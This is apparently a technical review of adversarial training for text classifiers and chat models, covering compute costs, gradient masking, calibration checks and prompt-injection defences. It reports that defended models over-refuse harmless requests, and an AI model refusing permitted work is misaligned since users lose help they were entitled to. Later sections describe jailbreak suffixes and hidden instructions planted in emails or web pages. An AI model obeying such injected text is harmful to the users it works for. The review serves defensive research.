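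Producing actual text takes far more compute. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries for an average film review, and each query is a forward pass. Altering one review therefore takes as much compute as 378 ordinary training steps. For generative models, R2D2's search takes about 2,570 units per example, about 130 times the 20 units that CAT's search takes.

### Measured times for classifiers

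Wang and Lin timed the training of RoBERTa on film-review sentences (SST2), pairs of news sentences (MRPC) and questions about social situations (SIQA). The table gives each time as a multiple of the ordinary training time.

| Defence | SST2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
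| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| High-temperature training | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. All three forms of adversarial training used five steps by default. PGD training took close to the predicted six times as long as ordinary training on SST2, but 10.2 times as long on MRPC, and FreeLB took only about half the predicted time. Fixed overheads such as loading data would lower these multiples, so they can't explain the 10.2.

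Wang and Lin call this overhead impractical for large-scale training, but it is less of a problem for the classifiers they tested. RoBERTa has 124 million parameters, SST2 has fewer than 7,000 training sentences, and they ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. Most developers can tolerate such a short job taking six times longer, unless they retrain often or try many settings.

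These classifiers lost little accuracy on clean text after adversarial training. Across four datasets and three models, PGD training changed clean accuracy by between −1.5 and +1.1 points. FreeLB lowered it in only one of the 12 cases.

### Measured costs for language models

He and colleagues compared the computation needed to train three language models they had turned into film-review classifiers. The table gives the computation per 512-token training text, in trillions of operations, and the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded after training. The low-rank method is their own.

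| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, operations | GCG success | Qwen2.5 3B, operations | GCG success | Pythia 1.4B, operations | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750.4 | 58 | 331.2 | 35 | 161.7 | 19 |
| CAT | 184.5 | 8 | 75.9 | 35 | 32.2 | 19 |
| Latent adversarial training | 167.0 | 2 | 66.4 | 10 | 28.6 | 14 |
| Low-rank method | 139.8 | 15 | 39.2 | 26 | 19.6 | 33 |

R2D2 needed between 4 and 20 times as much computation as CAT. The ratio is below 130 because this version of R2D2 searches for attacks in batches and reuses each attack for several training steps. The search still took more than 97% of R2D2's computation. On Llama, He and colleagues halved the batch size to protect clean accuracy, which spread the computation for each search over fewer training texts.

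The search takes up 20 of CAT's 24 units of computation. CAT uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, in this case less than 1% of the parameters. LoRA saves little computation because every gradient still has to pass through the frozen network.

Zhang and colleagues describe MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's but give no figures. That can't apply to the version with GCG suffixes in a tenth of the training mix, since those suffixes made training several times longer. Hu and colleagues' method needs extra computation to produce its training data. To obtain 1,600 training prompts, they generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours, ran the target model on them and had another model judge the replies.

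CAT can take only minutes because it only fine-tunes an existing model. Fu and Wang report training times of 336 seconds for Gemma 2B and between 801 and 988 seconds for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding their penalty on the embedding matrix lengthened training by 9% to 36%.

### A low-rank correction and a smaller attack model

He and colleagues set out to make both the search and the update in latent adversarial training cheaper. For the update, they freeze the model and train only a correction to the hidden states h at one layer, replacing each with

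h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R is a matrix of 64 perpendicular rows of length one. The correction replaces the part of h that lies along these rows with the learned values Wh + b and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and R has the single row (1, 0), a learned value of 1 changes the state to (1, 4). The number of parameters the method trains is at most 0.02% of the number in the model.

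The correction's effect depends on which tokens receive it. When He and colleagues applied it only to the last token on Pythia, GCG succeeded in 61% of attempts, compared with 26% when they applied it to the last 20. Attention carries information from earlier perturbed tokens to the last one, so correcting only that token leaves much of the perturbation in place.

One way to reduce the computation is to search for perturbations by running PGD on a smaller copy of the model, then apply them to the full one. The copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. The neurons removed are those whose activation multiplied by its gradient is smallest, as these have the least effect on the loss. On Pythia, this cut the computation per step by about 20%, while GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised the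 success rate to 89%, because the perturbations no longer worked well enough on the full model to train it. Removing a random quarter raised it to 95%.

Together, the two changes reduced computation per step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent adversarial training that updates all parameters. The reduction was 16% on Llama, 31% on Pythia and 41% on Qwen. Part of the reduction on Qwen comes from perturbing a later layer, which shortens the backward pass. The researchers' formula gives about 16% for an unpruned copy of Llama, so the Llama figure may leave out the reduction from pruning.

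Actual time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia and 12.7% on Qwen. Peak memory fell much further, by 56.6% on Pythia and 73.8% on Qwen. The Qwen run went from 56.4 to 14.8 gigabytes, which would fit on the 24-gigabyte card that Wang and Lin used. For someone without access to data-centre hardware, the memory saving probably matters more than the shorter running time.

The low-rank method is less robust than latent adversarial training on film reviews for all three models. On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded in 38% of attempts against the low-rank method, compared with 6% against latent adversarial training. The low-rank method was more robust on a Pythia spam filter, where GCG succeeded in 8% of attempts against it and 29% against latent adversarial training. He and colleagues ran GCG for only ten rounds and tested no chat models, so they measured the method's savings more thoroughly than its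 robustness.

### Lost capability and over-refusal

Adversarial training can make a chat model less capable or cause it to refuse harmless requests. Hu and colleagues measured both effects on Llama 3 8B. MMLU tests general knowledge and ARC tests school science, both with multiple-choice questions. XSTest measures how often a model complies with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as asking how to kill a computer process. All scores are percentages.

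| Llama 3 8B with | MMLU | ARC, harder questions | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.8 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 63.7 | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9 | 48.5 | 44.4 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 61.2 | 51.3 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 64.4 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Diffusion prompts and CAT | 63.9 | 52.1 | 46.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 63.6 | 53.3 | 67.2 |

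CAT lowered the general-knowledge score by only 0.1 points but reduced compliance by 19.6 points. The model evidently kept its knowledge but became more likely to refuse. Latent adversarial training also lowered the score on the harder science questions by 4.5 points, so it seems to have damaged capability somewhat.

The circuit-breaker model's compliance score isn't comparable with the others, because its developers included XSTest in its training. Its MMLU and ARC scores, which don't have this problem, show almost no loss of capability.

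Multiple-choice scores can miss part of the damage because such tests often compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse or ramble. Fu and Wang instead had a larger model compare their models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A score of 50% means the two sets of answers are equally good.

After CAT, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 91.1% to 77.1%, Llama 3.1 8B's from 86.0% to 45.7% and Mistral 7B's from 91.0% to 15.8%. These are large losses on requests that mostly don't sound alarming. The scores don't separate refusals from badly written answers, so worse writing could explain some of the loss.

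Different retention terms may explain part of the contrast with the small losses on MMLU. Fu and Wang used the version that trains on sample answers, while Hu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler penalty. But the two groups measured usefulness too differently for their results to show whether the retention term made a difference.

### Whether the loss is inherent

Some conflict between robustness and helpfulness seems unavoidable in principle. A model that learns to refuse everything within ε of a harmful request will also refuse any harmless request inside that ball. At CAT's usual radius of 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding size, however, the ball probably contains no other real request, because the embeddings of different words are generally further apart. Over-refusal at that radius would then come from how the model generalises, which different training data or settings could change.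 This argument is weaker for the models of Hu and colleagues, who removed the limit on the radius.

Their results suggest that the inner loop causes less than half of the over-refusal. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations reduced compliance from 66.0% to 53.6%, and adding perturbations reduced it further to 46.4%, so about 12 of the 20 lost points came from refusal training alone. Greater robustness also didn't always mean more refusals. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of attack prompts written by the diffusion model fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance stayed at around 40%.

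They also varied the strength of the retention term and the number of inner steps, and plotted compliance against robustness to prompts generated by a diffusion model. Their method was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every compliance level compared. It matched the earlier methods' robustness even when its compliance was close to the original model's. Better training data can thus improve the trade-off considerably. However, the curves cover only one model and one attack, which uses the same kind of prompt that their method trains on.

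Compliance also fell on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT, 46.4% with the method of Hu and colleagues and 38.8% with MixAT.

Small changes to the training procedure can have large effects. Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to CAT on Llama 3 8B and tried two ways of setting λ, the strength of the reweighting. When the model learned λ during training, the average attack success rate fell to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. When they solved for λ at every step, the average attack success rate was 4.5%, compared with 6.25% for CAT alone, and the model stayed about as useful as with CAT alone.

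Adding WARDEN to MixAT lowered the average attack success rate from 3.125% to 1.25% and raised the average usefulness score from 80.7% to 83.2%. Each of the four attacks was tried on 40 requests, so the lower rate means three fewer successful attacks out of 160.

The penalty on the embedding matrix had less consistent effects. In Fu and Wang's tests, it raised Vicuna 7B's answer-quality score from 36.7% to 65.1% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 45.7% to 29.7%. They had also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could account for much of Vicuna's recovery. Changing the penalty's strength produced no clear trend.

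These experiments suggest that much of the over-refusal in current models comes from the choice of data, loss weights and retention term. No model in them resisted every attack while still answering all the harmless requests it answered before adversarial training.

### What the alternatives cost

Objective-based defences avoid the inner loop but still need tuning. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing and three learning rates. If they tried every combination, tuning on SST2 took 15 runs, equivalent to about 16 ordinary training runs. FreeLB with its default attack settings and the same three learning rates took the equivalent of about eight ordinary runs, and trying five attack settings as well would raise that to 39. High-temperature training at a single fixed temperature took the equivalent of only about three.

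Circuit breakers need an extra forward pass through a frozen copy of the model, so each training text takes at most about four units of compute, compared with 24 for CAT. With any defence of a chat model, testing can take more compute than training. Zhang and colleagues used at least 1,162 GPU-hours for their experiments, and they limited the robustness tests to 40 harmful requests because attacks such as GCG take so much compute. A developer who compares many settings has to repeat such tests for each one.

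Many structural defences add computation to every prediction, whereas an adversarially trained model runs at its normal speed. Four training passes over SST2 take about 83,000 units of computation, and FreeLB adds about 133,000 more. A defence that classifies 100 altered copies of each input adds 99 units per prediction, so after about 1,300 sentences it has added more computation than FreeLB. Robust attention, which more than doubled BERT's running time, reaches that point after roughly 100,000 sentences. A busy spam filter would classify that many quickly, but a classifier for a small research project might never do so.

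## Whether measured robustness is real

Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the image defences they examined seemed robust because of gradient masking. The scale of a text classifier's scores can alone cause the same problem, which affects query-based attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

### More confidence, same predictions

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa in the ordinary way on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, then divided its logits by a small temperature before converting them into probabilities. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model gives every text the same label as before. Its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. Any text that fools one version of the model also fools the other, so accuracy rose only because TextFooler became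 worse at finding such texts.

The one-word classifier from earlier shows how this can happen. Its scores for "good", "fine" and "decent" are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 82%, 69% and 62% that the review is favourable. TextFooler can use these probabilities to identify "decent" as the most effective substitute. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores become 150, 80 and 50, and all three probabilities round to exactly 1 in single precision. TextFooler can then no longer use them to choose between the words.

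Overconfidence also disrupts the order in which TextFooler changes the words of a longer text. Raina and colleagues compared its word rankings on the ordinary and overconfident models and found an average rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only two labels, changing the temperature wouldn't reorder the words if the arithmetic were exact, so rounding probably explains most of the difference.

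Gradients can disappear in the same way. At a temperature of 0.01, the gradient of the loss at "good" has a length of about 10⁻⁶³, which rounds to zero in single precision and leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

A very high temperature also hides the differences between words by moving every probability towards 50%, but this had a smaller effect on the film reviews, where the underconfident model scored 20.98% under TextFooler. The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. Overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79% on news articles, but only from 5.77% to 16.62% on tweets sorted by emotion.

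### Calibrating before the attack

An attacker who can see the logits can recover the lost signal by calibrating the model:

1. Collect ordinary labelled texts and find the temperature T that gives the lowest average loss on them.
2. Run the attack using the rescaled probabilities.
3. Send the altered texts to the original model.

Calibrating the overconfident model brought its accuracy under TextFooler back down to 17.82%, the same as the ordinary model's. Confidence doesn't have to match accuracy exactly for this to work. After calibration, average confidence was 90.36%, well below the ordinary model's 97.08%, but the attack worked equally well.

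Calibration failed on the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50.00%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the fitting procedure struggles because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. When they instead searched for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage, accuracy fell to 17.82%. Platt scaling, another calibration method, did far worse and raised the model's apparent accuracy to 70.33%. A tester therefore needs to check that the rescaled probabilities are reasonable before concluding that a defence has passed.

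A service could block this kind of calibration by returning only rounded probabilities, but it could also withhold the scores altogether, which requires no special training. If a service exposes usable scores, an attacker can fit the temperature using only queries with unaltered texts. Raina and colleagues note that these queries look much less suspicious than the many similar queries needed to search for the most damaging temperature.

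### Adversarial training with normalised gradients

Developers can also make a model overconfident by accident. In 2023, Latorre and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training that combines the gradients from several perturbations of the same input. Raina and colleagues found that models trained this way were almost always close to 100% confident. The cause was gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to length one before every update. When Raina and colleagues replaced it with clipping, which shortens only gradients above a set length, average confidence fell back to 97.16%.

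They don't explain why normalisation has this effect. One likely reason is that when the model already classifies a batch of texts well, the gradient is normally small and hardly changes the parameters. Normalisation gives that batch as much influence as any other, so training keeps increasing the model's confidence.

The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes, in percent, before and after calibration.

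| Training | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.42 | 20.46 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 47.22 | 18.79 | 53.03 | 21.36 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 19.90 | 26.70 | 26.74 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.02 | 17.73 | 64.45 | 25.20 |
| FreeLB | 19.51 | 19.50 | 24.55 | 24.35 |
| High temperature (T = 200), normalised gradients | 56.62 | 26.83 | 61.01 | 31.49 |

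PGD training with normalised gradients scored 58.02% against TextFooler before calibration but 17.73% after it, no better than ordinary training. It still kept a gain of about five points against PWWS. When gradients were not normalised, calibration barely changed the results for PGD training or FreeLB. A small change to the training code can therefore introduce masking by overconfidence, even though such masking is not inherent to adversarial training.

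The remaining gains were small, at about two points under TextFooler and four to six under PWWS. Raina and colleagues used the same default settings as Wang and Lin. A longer search might have produced more real robustness, as it did with the method of Latorre and colleagues. Increasing the inner steps from three to seven lowered that method's score under PWWS from 61.07% to 40.06% before calibration but raised it from 23.08% to 31.21% after calibration, although results varied a lot between training runs.

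### Random masking

A defence can also mislead the attacker by adding noise to its scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) describes tests of a classifier that hides random words in the input and averages its predictions over k masked copies. The classifier tended to do best with a single copy and became more vulnerable as k increased. If hiding words made the classifier itself more robust, averaging over more copies should not make it easier to attack.

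With one copy, the score depends heavily on which words are hidden, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a word swap has helped. Averaging over several copies reduces this noise and makes helpful swaps easier to find. The researchers concluded that most of the classifier's robustness came from obscuring the attack. They also tested a version that uses gradients instead of chance to choose which words to hide. Attacks on this version tended to succeed less often as it hid more words, and noise can't explain that improvement.

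### How much high-temperature training really helps

DeBERTa trained at T = 200 scored 56.62% under TextFooler before calibration and 26.83% after it. The calibrated model trained at T = 1 scored 18.79%. The real gain was therefore about 8 points, but without calibration it would have appeared to be about 38.

An 8-point gain is still larger than the gain from either PGD training or FreeLB with default settings. But results for high-temperature training varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points. Combining it with adversarial training did not help further under TextFooler. Accuracy was 24.55% with PGD training and 25.17% with FreeLB.

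The gain from raising the temperature also disappeared on a larger dataset. When Raina and colleagues trained on 10,000 of their 96,000 news articles, raising the temperature to 20 increased accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 32.33% to 38.33%. With all 96,000 articles, every temperature they tried above 1 lowered accuracy, from 29.46% at a temperature of 1 to 23.50% at 20. They leave explaining this difference to future work.

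PGD training scored 45.86% on the same news dataset, against 31.63% for ordinary training. These figures are uncalibrated, but calibration hardly affected either method on film reviews, so much of the 14-point gain is probably real. Adversarial training therefore seems the better of the two defences on the full news dataset, even with its default settings.

### Comparing two tests on the same film reviews

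In the benchmark of Wang and Lin, high-temperature training raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on film reviews from 9.94% to 47.84%. That gain of 38 points is nearly five times the calibrated gain that Raina and colleagues measured. Both groups used the same dataset from Pang and Lee's 2005 collection, which Wang and Lin call MR, with about 8,530 reviews for training, 1,066 for validation and 1,066 for testing. Both also used TextAttack's default version of TextFooler.

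Wang and Lin do not describe calibrating their models before attacking them. They attribute the method's success to correcting overconfidence, but high-temperature training leaves a model extremely confident at test time.

The experiments also differ in other ways:

- Wang and Lin trained at T = 10, while the main experiments of Raina and colleagues on this dataset used T = 200.
- Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients, and Wang and Lin mention no such step. At T = 200, normalisation raised clean accuracy from 85.12% to 87.55% but left calibrated accuracy under TextFooler almost unchanged.
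- Raina and colleagues trained for five passes at a fixed initial learning rate. Wang and Lin trained for four passes and chose the best of three learning rates using the validation data.
- Wang and Lin specify version 3 of DeBERTa, while Raina and colleagues name only the base model.
- Raina and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs. Wang and Lin give one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation.

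The difference in temperature can't explain the gap, because Raina and colleagues also tested T = 10. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler, with their calibrated results on the left and Wang and Lin's on the right.

| Model | T = 1, calibrated | T = 10, calibrated | No defence, no calibration described | T = 10, no calibration described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01 | 25.88 | 3.94 | 35.27 |
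| RoBERTa | 17.01 | 21.96 | 6.75 | 42.40 |
| DeBERTa | 18.79 | 23.23 | 9.94 | 47.84 |

The gains are 4 to 5 points with calibration and 31 to 38 points in the other experiment. All three models show the same pattern, so the version of DeBERTa is unlikely to explain the difference.

Calibration doesn't explain everything, however. Undefended BERT scored 3.94% in Wang and Lin's experiment and 21.01% in the other, although its clean accuracy was about 85% in both. Calibration hardly affects an ordinary model, so the two groups must also have trained or attacked their models differently. That difference made Wang and Lin's undefended models easier to fool, so it doesn't readily explain why their high-temperature models were harder to fool.

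The number of queries used against the high-temperature model is also evidence of masking. On SST2, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextBugger was 52.50% with adversarial label smoothing and 56.84% with high-temperature training. The attack averaged 49 queries per text on the model with label smoothing and 102 on the high-temperature model. It made about twice as many queries for a similar result, which could happen if most word changes appeared to make no progress.

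Most of the 38-point gain is therefore probably masking, unless Wang and Lin calibrated their models without saying so. If their DeBERTa model had gained only the 4.4 points that Raina and colleagues measured at T = 10, it would have scored about 14%, still above TAVAT's 10.60% but below label smoothing's 17.45%. Label smoothing also changes confidence, but it discourages extreme values, so its result is less suspect. High-temperature training's 31-point lead over TAVAT on SST2 is doubtful for the same reason as its lead on film reviews. Calibrating the models and repeating the attacks would show how much of either lead is real.

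### Checks for a false result

If an attack succeeds in any of the following checks, the original robustness figure was too high, but a defence that passes them all may still not be robust.

1. Calibrate the model. Fit a temperature on ordinary texts, check that the probabilities have become reasonable, and repeat the attack. This should usually come first because it adjusts only one number and needs no new attack.

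2. Give the attack more steps. The tester can also start from more random points or allow more queries. If an attacker may change the embeddings without any limit, nearly every attack on a classifier should succeed, because the attacker could replace them with the embeddings of a text that has a different label. If many attacks still fail, the search is probably at fault. Extra steps are no help, though, when the gradient has rounded to zero.

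3. Transfer attacks from another model. Altered texts that were built on an undefended model should not do more damage to the defended model than a direct attack does. In the tests by Raina and colleagues, the model trained with the method of Latorre and colleagues scored 66.73% under a direct DeepWordBug attack and 48.53% on texts transferred from an ordinary model. The transferred texts revealed a problem but greatly understated it, since calibration reduced the score to 22.89%. With BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, transferred texts did less damage than the direct attack. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

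4. Use attacks that need no gradients. These can expose a defence that only disrupts gradients, which might explain GCG's 0.8% success rate against one version of Inverse Language Modeling. However, TextFooler needs no gradients and overconfidence still misled it, so the tests should include an attack that sees only the predicted labels. Changing the temperature can't affect such an attack, although it may need many more queries.

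5. Adapt the attack to the defence. The tester should work out how the defence might mislead the search and then try to remove that obstacle, for example by averaging the scores of a randomised classifier over many queries. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to break most of the 12 language-model defences they tested, with success rates above 90%.

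## Whether perturbed embeddings stand for attacks in words

A model can withstand every perturbation in a ball around its embeddings, with no gradient masking, and still fail against attacks that change the text itself. Attackers swap, insert and rewrite words, and most of the resulting inputs lie outside the ball. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore protects against most of these attacks only if the robustness extends to inputs that the training didn't cover.

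### What the ball contains and leaves out

Almost all the vectors in a ball around a word's embedding correspond to no word, and the ball can leave out words an attacker could use, as it left out "decent" in the one-word example. Perturbing embeddings also can't change the number of tokens, whatever the ball's radius, so it doesn't cover inserted sentences or GCG suffixes.

Training against perturbations within a ball around each embedding can also protect against word swaps that fall outside it. Swapping token a for token b changes the loss by about (e_b − e_a) · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a's embedding. This estimate is at most the distance between the two embeddings times the length of g. The training tends to shorten g, so it should also limit the damage from more distant words. This holds only if the loss is roughly linear between the two embeddings, which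 is less likely the further apart they are.

### Mixing the embeddings of synonyms

ASCC and DNE replace the ball with a shape built from real words. If e₁ to e_m are the embeddings of a word and its listed synonyms, the perturbation set at that position is their convex hull, which contains every blend

Σ π_j e_j, where the weights π_j are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Each synonym is in the hull, because giving it all the weight produces its embedding. A model that predicted the correct label throughout the hull at every position would therefore resist every combination of listed synonyms. The hull is continuous, so the inner loop can search it with gradients instead of trying combinations of words.

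Most points in the hull are still blends of word embeddings that don't correspond to any text. ASCC discourages such blends with a penalty that pushes their weights towards a single word. DNE samples blends at random during training and widens the hull to include synonyms of synonyms.

The hull's protection depends on how well the synonym list covers the attacker's substitutions. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, ASCC and DNE did better than FreeLB's ordinary ball against TextFooler on news articles only when the defenders had the attacker's synonyms. The hull helps little against misspellings or a completely rewritten request, because neither is a choice from a list of synonyms.

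### Training on altered text

Discrete adversarial training avoids the mismatch between perturbed embeddings and attacks in words by training on altered text. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared this method with training on perturbed embeddings. They trained BERT to classify short and long film reviews, then tested it with four word-substitution attacks.

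The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. The "altered text" column shows the range for three methods that train on the output of an attack. Back-translation adds reviews translated into another language and back, without any attack.

| Attack and reviews | Ordinary training | Altered text | Back-translation | Perturbed embeddings (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, short | 82.1 | 77.9–79.7 | 72.8 | 87.8 |
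| TextFooler, long | 80.6 | 65.3–86.5 | 45.9 | 94.7 |
| A2T, short | 33.8 | 26.5–30.8 | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| A2T, long | 59.5 | 43.7–51.1 | 36.4 | 43.0 |
| Average of four attacks, short | 62.0 | 56.1–57.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| Average of four attacks, long | 63.8 | 49.2–59.5 | 41.6 | 66.2 |

Models trained on altered text were more robust on average than models trained with PGD on embeddings. PGD training made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler than ordinary training did, but it protected BERT against A2T better than all three text methods did. A2T uses the gradient to choose which words to replace, and PGD training changes that gradient. PGD training may have corrected the weaknesses that A2T exploits, or only made them harder to find. The TextFooler results suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

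However, the PGD settings were weak. Altinisik and colleagues used three steps and a radius of 0.003, whereas Li and colleagues had needed a much larger radius to make PGD training effective against TextFooler. Perturbations this small are evidently a poor substitute for word swaps, but larger ones might have done much better.

Back-translation was the most robust method on long reviews, although it does not search for damaging inputs. Some of the benefit of training on altered text may therefore come from more varied wording rather than from worst-case inputs.

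Training on perturbed embeddings also raised accuracy on unaltered short reviews from 85.3% to 86.6%, while the three text methods lowered it to between 83.6% and 84.6%. On the long reviews it took 158 minutes, about twice as long as ordinary training, while the text methods took around 1,500 minutes or more.

### From embeddings to jailbreak prompts

Chat models provide better evidence that the protection extends to attacks in text. Fu and Wang trained six open models with CAT and tested them against six text attacks. Four append a suffix to the request, while PAIR rewrites it and DeepInception places it inside a fictional story. CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 model-attack pairs. On Vicuna 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, DeepInception's fell from 37.6% to zero.

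CAT's training included none of these prompts, and prompts with added tokens are outside the perturbation ball at any radius. Part of the reduction may come from general damage to the models, since CAT also made several of them much worse at answering ordinary instructions. But the perturbations do matter in some cases, since CAPO without them gave almost no protection against GCG.

Fu and Wang also offer a mathematical explanation. They analyse a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that normally turns attention scores into probabilities. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved example, whose answer the model has to predict. An embedding matrix W turns each example's input vector into an embedding.

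During training, an attacker can move the embedding of each solved example by up to ε. The attacker at test time imitates a jailbreak suffix by moving the last M solved examples by up to ρ before the model embeds them. The expected squared error under this attack is at most

C (1 + Mρ²/N²) Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W after training, σ_min is the smallest of them, and C and C′ are constants. The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound if the singular values stay the same. If they all equal 1, increasing ε from 0.5 to 2 makes the first term 16 times smaller.

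The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, that the weights start from particular values, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. It also assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker at test time also makes continuous changes. A move of length ρ before the embedding step becomes a move of at most σ_max ρ after it, where σ_max is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. A large enough training ball therefore covers the whole attack, so transfer is much easier here than between vectors and words.

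Fu and Wang argue that their setting resembles a real language model because looking up an embedding also multiplies a matrix by a vector, in this case one with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Swapping one word for another moves this vector a distance of √2, so a bound that holds for all moves of that length would cover word swaps. But the theorem's inputs are random vectors without this structure, and its task is regression with one linear layer, which is very different from deciding whether to refuse a request.

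The bound also never falls below C′. If W stays fixed and ε becomes very large, the trained model's prediction approaches zero for every query. No attacker can then change the answer, but only because the answer no longer depends on the input. A chat model that refused every request would be robust in the same sense.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried perturbed embeddings as a defence against these attacks and found no benefit. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the hidden instruction. Their baseline used hidden instructions written from a fixed template.

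They also trained six continuous versions, which added ten adjustable vectors to each hidden instruction. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The inner loop adjusted them over five or ten gradient steps to make the unwanted answer more probable. The table gives the success rate of fixed text attacks and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, both in percent.

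| Training | Gradient steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text | none | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Vectors scattered through the instruction | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| Vectors scattered through the instruction | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
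| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

Taking more steps reduced the attack success rate wherever the vectors were placed, but it also damaged the model's general knowledge. None of the six versions matched training on fixed text.

However, the test favours the baseline, which was trained on fixed text that closely resembles the test attacks. Three attacks that could adapt their wording to the baseline model succeeded in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues tested the continuous versions only on fixed attacks, so it is unknown which kind of training would better resist adaptive ones. Their design also differs from CAT, which moves the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding new vectors.

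Searching over text worked much better. For each training example, an attacker model proposed up to 240 wordings of the hidden instruction, and training used the most effective one. This reduced the success rates of the three adaptive attacks to between 23.5% and 31.9%. The SecPO loss, which compares the model's behaviour with that of the original model on the same input without the injection, reduced them further, to between 7.0% and 12.3%. GCG succeeded in only 5.8% of attempts on the final model, although the training included no gradient-based attacks. Training on text attacks can therefore also protect against attacks that use gradients.

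The search took 18 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs, but its results are reusable. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.6 27B on the saved text, the three adaptive attacks succeeded in 1.8% to 13.3% of cases, compared with 90.1% to 94.0% for the older method. A developer couldn't reuse perturbed embeddings this way, because each model has its own embedding space.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives a more favourable result for continuous perturbations. Its prompt-injection detector is a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. A separate, fixed encoder turns each sentence into a vector. A second vector records how much the sentence changes the encoding of the user's request and the whole document. The classifier takes both vectors as input, 2,048 numbers in total.

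They compared two ways of making the classifier robust. One takes a single gradient step on the 2,048 numbers, changing each by at most 25% of the average magnitude in its half of the list. The other trains on paraphrases that a language model wrote in advance. For the test, a stronger language model rewrote each hidden instruction over six rounds, using the result of every attempt.

Without adversarial training, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, and 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The table shows how both figures changed with the weight given to adversarial examples in training.

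| Weight of adversarial examples | Tasks completed, perturbations | Attack success, perturbations | Tasks completed, paraphrases | Attack success, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

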